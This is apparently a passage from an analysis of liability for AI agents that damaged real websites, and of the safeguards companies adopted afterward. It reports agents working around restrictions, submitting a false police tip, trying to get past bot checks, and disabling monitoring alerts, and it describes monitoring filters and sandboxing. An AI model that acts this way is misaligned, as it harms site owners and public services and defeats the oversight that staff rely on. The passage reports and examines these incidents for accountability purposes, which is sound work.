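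Pusateri's point is a fair objection to suing only one company, and a judge might consider normal industry practice when deciding what precautions were reasonable. But it also helps the other side, because if every major lab knew that agents misbehave this way, OpenAI can hardly claim it was surprised by the risk.

A company that trains agents decides what they practise, which websites they can reach and how closely anyone watches them. A website's owner controls none of this, so the company can usually prevent harm more cheaply, and making it pay for the harm would give it a reason to do so. This argument is strongest for break-ins and weaker for overloads, where each agent may have done something the site allows and the owner could have protected the service better, as the outage in May showed.

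### Other companies' agents

OpenAI is right that the problem extends beyond its own agents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

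In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anyone may submit a tip through the site's form, just as anyone may edit Wikipedia, so the agent could leave something for a person to check without breaking in.

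Transluce's *Incident Investigations* adds models from three more developers. In a note dated 14 October, volunteers described models trying to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during runs of public benchmarks. The models were MiniMax's M3 and M2.7, the GLM 5 and 5.2 models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's xAI. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

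The note is evidence about how these models behave, but someone other than their developers may have been running them. A developer might then blame the user, while the user might say the model did something nobody asked for. Hawley's bill would allow for fault on both sides by covering reckless design and reckless deployment.

In two other notes from October, Transluce could identify neither the model nor the operator. One note was about searches of historical newspapers, and the other was about agents that used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a single exam question. A liability law would not help in such cases until someone worked out whose agents they were.

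### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

By November, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Its earlier plans included more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These steps address the right problems, but outsiders have few ways to check how well they work.

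Bonta noted in his complaint OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Staff can't rely on a monitor that an agent can disable, especially when they need it most, so the controls have to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

Searching old records is also expensive. In September, OpenAI put the cost of searching its logs at half a million dollars a day. At that rate, one week would cost about as much as Wikimedia spends on internet hosting in a year. OpenAI can afford that, but a university library or a volunteer wiki could not afford a similar search. This supports Wikimedia's argument that AI companies should do more of the investigating.

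Anthropic had already installed a real-time filter, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The filter looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could well stop an attempted break-in. It seems less likely to catch a false tip or a sandbox edit by an agent that is allowed to be online, because that agent's internet access is expected.

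In October the company went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As long as the barrier holds, those tests cannot affect other people's websites, but they also no longer measure how an agent copes with the real web. Copies could make up for part of that loss. Wikipedia's text and Wikidata's data are free to download, so a developer could host its own versions and let agents read, query and even edit them. A bad edit would then affect only the developer's copy, and the developer would pay for the servers.
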